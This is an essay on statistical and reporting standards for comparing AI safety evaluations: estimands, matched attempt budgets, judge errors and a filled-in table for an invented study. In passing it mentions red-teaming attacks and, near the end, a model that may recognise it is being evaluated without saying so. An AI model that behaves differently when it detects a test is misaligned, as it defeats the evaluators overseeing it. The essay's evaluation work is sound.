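In January 2026 NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but the document still seems to be a draft, since NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

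The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 lists comparability between models as a design principle. It also calls for evaluators to document their settings and consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

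The draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting that evaluators can trade against cost. The Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times in their tests of 14 models, want repeated trials to be compulsory, because two agents can both complete 70 per cent of tasks while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones on each run. Evaluators can't tell these agents apart from a single run per task, although the agents' any-of-K curves would look very different.

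In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring must always match in comparisons. It also asks evaluators to record which company hosted the model, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on, and to keep logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guidance as the Network's first.

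However, it leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and *propensity* tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many comparisons that matter for safety are of these two kinds. It also leaves out tests of agents and *uplift studies*, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. NIST has begun to cover uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" is short for super intelligence), a draft open for comment until February 2027.

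STREAM, from 2025, is a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in their model reports. Every Eval Ever is a data format and shared repository for test results. According to Reuel and colleagues, it accepts output from several common testing programs and has fields for the main generation settings and for whether the model's developer ran the test. A shared format makes differences in settings easy to see, but someone still has to decide whether they matter.

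The two papers that deal directly with safety comparisons differ in their recommendations. Chouldechova and colleagues focus on definitions and the judge's errors, while Beyer and colleagues focus on budgets and manual checks.

| Guidance | Scope | What it asks for in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capability | Settings, trials per question, a measure of uncertainty |
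| The Network's guidance | Automated capability tests | The same graders, plus records of settings, effort, host, safeguards and logs |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in model reports | How the developer ran and scored the test |
| Every Eval Ever | Benchmark results in general | Temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template, reasoning setting |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Attack success rates | A defined estimand, prompts that are really harmful, the judge's error rates |
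| Beyer and colleagues | Attacks and defences | A matched budget or success rate, several judges, about 100 outputs checked by hand, refusals of harmless requests |

### What medical trials report

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. Under CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, authors should describe each group's treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it. They must also state how many patients in each group dropped out or were left out of the analysis, and why. For a yes-or-no outcome, the checklist recommends reporting the effect as both a difference and a ratio, with intervals.

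The ICH E9(R1) guideline, which an international body of drug regulators and companies adopted in 2019, lists five parts of an estimand: the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary (such as a difference in rates) and the handling of *intercurrent events*. Intercurrent events occur after treatment begins and change the outcome or its meaning, as when a patient switches to another drug.

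Four of the parts carry over easily to a safety study. Arms replace treatments, requests replace patients, and the study still needs an outcome and a summary. Intercurrent events are the part that AI papers most often leave vague. Suppose a filter cuts off a model's answer halfway through. In a study of the whole product, the answer would count as safe because the user never received the harmful part. A study of the model alone would be about what the model would have written without the filter. The diabetes trial with two estimands involved the same choice.

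Researchers do not always follow reporting standards. None of the trials in Cro and colleagues' review stated its estimand in full, although many probably began before the 2019 guideline. Beyer and colleagues therefore want conferences to make reporting requirements mandatory, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

### A proposed standard

The standard proposed here combines this guidance with the repairs for each kind of mismatch. No institute or journal has adopted it. It consists of a sentence that defines the estimand and a table with one column per arm.

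The sentence should name the two arms, the population of requests, what counts as a failure, how many attempts count and what happens to answers that are blocked, cut off or unreadable. For example:

*The difference, before and after safety training, in the share of harmful requests from eight listed categories for which at least one of two answers gives usable help, with each answer allowed to run to its end.*

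The table lists the settings for each arm, from the model version to the smoothing of any curves. In the last column, the authors should explain every difference between the arms and state which arm it probably favors, or write "unknown" if they don't know. Readers can then quickly see whether the differences mostly favor the paper's claim.

The standard applies only to comparisons. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a lot of red-teaming aims to show that a failure is possible. One clear example is enough for that, and there is no second condition to match.

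### Running the study in order

The first step is to fix the rules before either arm runs. Researchers write the estimand sentence, fill in the table and decide how to treat refusals, retries and missing answers. They do any tuning on prompts outside the comparison. The Network considers it best practice to also have the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, reviewed and approved before testing starts. A small team can get most of the same benefit from a dated file in a public repository.

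Researchers should next run the same-model test on a model that fails fairly often, since a very safe one could hide a mismatch between the procedures. They should look at the confidence interval for the gap, because a gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. With 200 requests per procedure and a failure rate of about 20 per cent, the interval extends about 8 points either way. That is precise enough if they expect to report an improvement of 30 points, but not if they expect one of 5. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 3,000 requests per procedure.

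To test a difference that arises after the model has answered, such as a new judge or exclusion rule, researchers can run the same stored answers through both procedures. This avoids generating new answers and removes sampling noise. Even when the table shows no differences, a short run of the test is worthwhile because it can expose software faults. Researchers still need to check the judge's decisions by hand on outputs from each arm.

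If the test finds a gap, the researchers should change one of the procedures and test again. If they can't remove the gap, they should report its size next to the main result.

The third step is to interleave the arms by sending each request to both models at about the same time and in random order. This protects the comparison from unannounced changes. Suppose the judge's developer updates it halfway through the study, and the new version flags 5 percentage points more of the outputs. If the old model ran first, the new model would look 5 points worse. With interleaved runs, both scores rise by about 2.5 points and the gap stays the same. If people grade the outputs, the outputs should be shuffled too. Tests of agents also need files and accounts to be reset after each run so that one arm can't affect the other.

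While the study runs, researchers should store every output in full, along with the request, the arm, the attempt number, the time, the reason the model stopped, the judge's verdict and any retries. The Network adds the version of the test code and a label that separates trial runs from final ones. Somebody can then count attempts differently or try another judge without running the models again.

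The fifth step is to analyse the arms at the smallest budget that both received. If one arm had ten attempts per request and the other had four, the main result should use four. The same applies to attack steps and the number of checkpoints tested. For attacks, Beyer and colleagues suggest the alternative of fixing the success rate and comparing the budget each attack needs to reach it. If one attack succeeds on half the requests after 20 queries and another after 200, the first is more efficient in queries, though not necessarily in computing time. Papers have measured budgets in queries, processor time, money and arithmetic operations, so a study should state which it matched.

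Finally, researchers report an interval for the difference between the arms. Separate intervals for each arm are not a substitute, because they don't reflect the precision gained by giving both arms the same requests. Following CONSORT, the paper should give both the difference and the ratio, since falls from 2 to 1 per cent and from 60 to 30 per cent both halve the rate but mean very different things to a user.

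### The table filled in for an invented study

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to be safer and reports that its failure rate fell from 36 to 9 per cent. The abstract states that training removed three quarters of the failures. This is the table the laboratory should have published:

| | Old model | New model | Difference and likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | March release | September version | The intended comparison |
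| Prompts | 400 requests | The same 400 | None |
| Samples per prompt | 10 | 2 | New score is noisier |
| Attempts counted | Any of 10 | Any of 2 | Strongly favors new |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, no top-k or top-p | Same | None |
| Effort and token limits | No reasoning, 4,000 tokens | No reasoning, 1,000 tokens | Favors new, because some answers stop early |
| System prompt | None | None | None |
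| Judge version | March | September | Unknown until both grade the same answers |
| Exclusions | None | 20 requests with a cut-off answer | Probably favors new, because refusals are short |
| Checkpoint rule | Released version | Lowest failure rate of five, on these prompts | Favors new, by up to about 1.7 points |
| Smoothing | None | None | None |

All the differences with a known direction favor the new model. To measure their effect, the researchers tested the old model with the new model's procedure, using two answers per request, the lower token limit, the September judge and the same exclusion rule. The old model scored about 11 per cent. The change of procedure therefore accounts for about 25 of the 27 points.

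The researchers can repair most of the comparison from what they have stored. They first use the unbiased formula to turn the old model's ten answers into an any-of-2 rate of 14.4 per cent. Then they regrade the new model's answers with the March judge and find six more requests with a failure. Lastly, they let the new model finish its cut-off answers from where each one stopped, and find that eight of the 20 excluded requests have a failure. Drawing fresh answers instead would replace long answers with shorter ones and could introduce another bias.

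| Repairs made so far | Old model | New model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 36% | 9% | 27 |
| Two attempts in both arms | 14.4% | 8.9% | 5.5 |
| The same judge as well | 14.4% | 10.5% | 3.9 |
| All 400 requests as well | 14.4% | 12.0% | 2.4 |

The abstract claims an improvement of three quarters, but the like-for-like comparison shows only a sixth. If both models fail only on the same 160 requests, with equal risk on each, the 95 per cent interval for the paired difference runs from −0.7 to 5.5 points. This interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that training helped. The comparison also still favours the new model in one way, because the researchers chose its checkpoint using the same prompts.

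The data also do not show that training failed. Drawing eight more answers per request from the new model, 3,200 in total, would narrow the interval to about ±1.8 points, which would exclude zero if the gap stayed at 2.4 points. Removing the checkpoint's advantage would require testing both models on new requests.

### Objections

Requiring more prompts and more reruns could shut out university researchers, because attacks such as GCG take so much compute to run. Beyer and colleagues raise this serious objection themselves. They also point out that image generation advanced rapidly while researchers relied on measures that many had criticised, so a field can make progress with poor measurement.

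That last point is about whether a field finds better methods over time. It is less reassuring when a developer cites one comparison as a reason to release a model, because people may use the model before a later study corrects the mistake. Many repairs cost nothing because they only require using less data. In the invented study, cutting ten attempts to two removed 21.5 of the 27 points without generating new outputs. Rerunning old attacks is the expensive part, but stored outputs from earlier papers would often make it unnecessary.

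Filling in forms also takes time. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists duplicate work and that few people have taken up this kind of documentation. They prefer to collect the information automatically and accept incomplete records. Most rows of the table could come from the testing software's configuration files. Readers need the last column most, but a person has to fill it in because it takes judgement to say which way a difference points.

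With closed interfaces, researchers can't report settings that a company hides or won't let them change. The table should mark these settings "fixed by provider" or "unknown", and give the dates of the test and the name of the host. A blank is less informative because it could equally mean that the authors forgot, and blanks are very common in the public record. Interleaving also helps, because a hidden update mid-study will reach both arms if they use the same service. If the arms use different services, an update to one can still distort the result. Repeating a small set of requests at the start and end of the study would reveal a large change.

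Some prompts, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. Researchers can still show that both arms received the same prompts, which a fair comparison requires. They can publish the number of prompts in each category and a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if the contents change. An outside group with access to the file can then confirm that two studies used the same one.

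A trusted body could also hold the prompts and test everyone's models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme where outside developers submit models and NIST tests them on unseen data. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. This arrangement would suit hazardous prompts, but it makes everyone depend on one organisation's choice of questions and grader.

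The last objection is that uniform settings can understate how well a model performs. The proposed table therefore allows either identical settings or each model's best ones. If the settings differ, the last column should give the reason and the number of settings tried for each arm. Researchers should report both comparisons when they can. Suppose a new model is 10 points safer than the old one at shared settings but only 2 points safer when each runs at its best settings. In that case, training has mostly made the model less sensitive to its settings, which may still be valuable to people who won't tune them.

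Nothing in the table can correct for a model recognising a test, as Fable 5.2 may have done. The Network asks evaluators to report when a model says it is being evaluated, but notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### A minimum version for small teams

A team with little money can skip the full attempt curve and the separate same-model run. It should still write the estimand sentence and fill in the table, which together take perhaps an hour. Both arms should receive the same prompts and number of attempts, and one frozen judge should grade everything on the same day. The team should keep all the outputs and report an interval for the difference. As a substitute for the same-model run, it can ask, at no cost, what score a single model would get in each column.

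Researchers also need to check some of the judge's decisions by hand. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. A comparison should use 100 from each arm, shuffled together so that the person checking doesn't know which model wrote each output. At two minutes each, 200 outputs take less than seven hours.

A check of this size finds only large problems. If the judge is wrong on 10 per cent of outputs in both arms, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between its two error rates will extend about 8 points either way. But large problems do occur. When Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million outputs, the measured success rates differed by up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and up to 24 per cent across models. Running a second judge on the stored outputs is therefore also worth the small expense, and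 wide disagreement between the judges shows where to concentrate the reading.

### When a mismatched result is still usable

Some mismatched comparisons still support their claim because the mismatch works against it, as in the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can also put a lower limit on the improvement. Suppose an old model fails on 20 per cent of requests with one attempt each, and a new model fails on 12 per cent with ten attempts each. At any equal number of attempts from one to ten, the new model's failure rate is at least 8 percentage points lower, before allowing for sampling error.

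This reasoning works only if researchers know which way each difference in the table biases the result. They know this for the number of attempts but not for temperature, so a study that also changed the temperature could not rely on the argument. Researchers also can't assume that two opposing biases cancel out unless they have measured both. The result supports only the claim that one arm is better, because a difference of "at least 8 points" could mean that the new model is slightly safer or much safer.

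Beyer and colleagues allow a similar exception for attacks. They say that when neither budget nor success rate is matched, results are often not comparable unless one method is better on every measure. If one attack succeeds more often than another while using fewer queries and less computing time, the two can be compared without matching those quantities.

A bias that favors the claim is tolerable if its largest possible effect is much smaller than the reported gap. In the invented study, the 20 excluded requests are 5 per cent of the total. Even if the new model had failed on all of them, its published rate would have risen only from 8.9 to 13.5 per cent. If everything else had matched, that would still have been a large fall from 36 per cent. The effect of the difference between two attempts and ten could be as large as the gap, since a model that fails on 9 per cent of requests in two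 attempts could fail on anything from 9 to about 38 per cent in ten.
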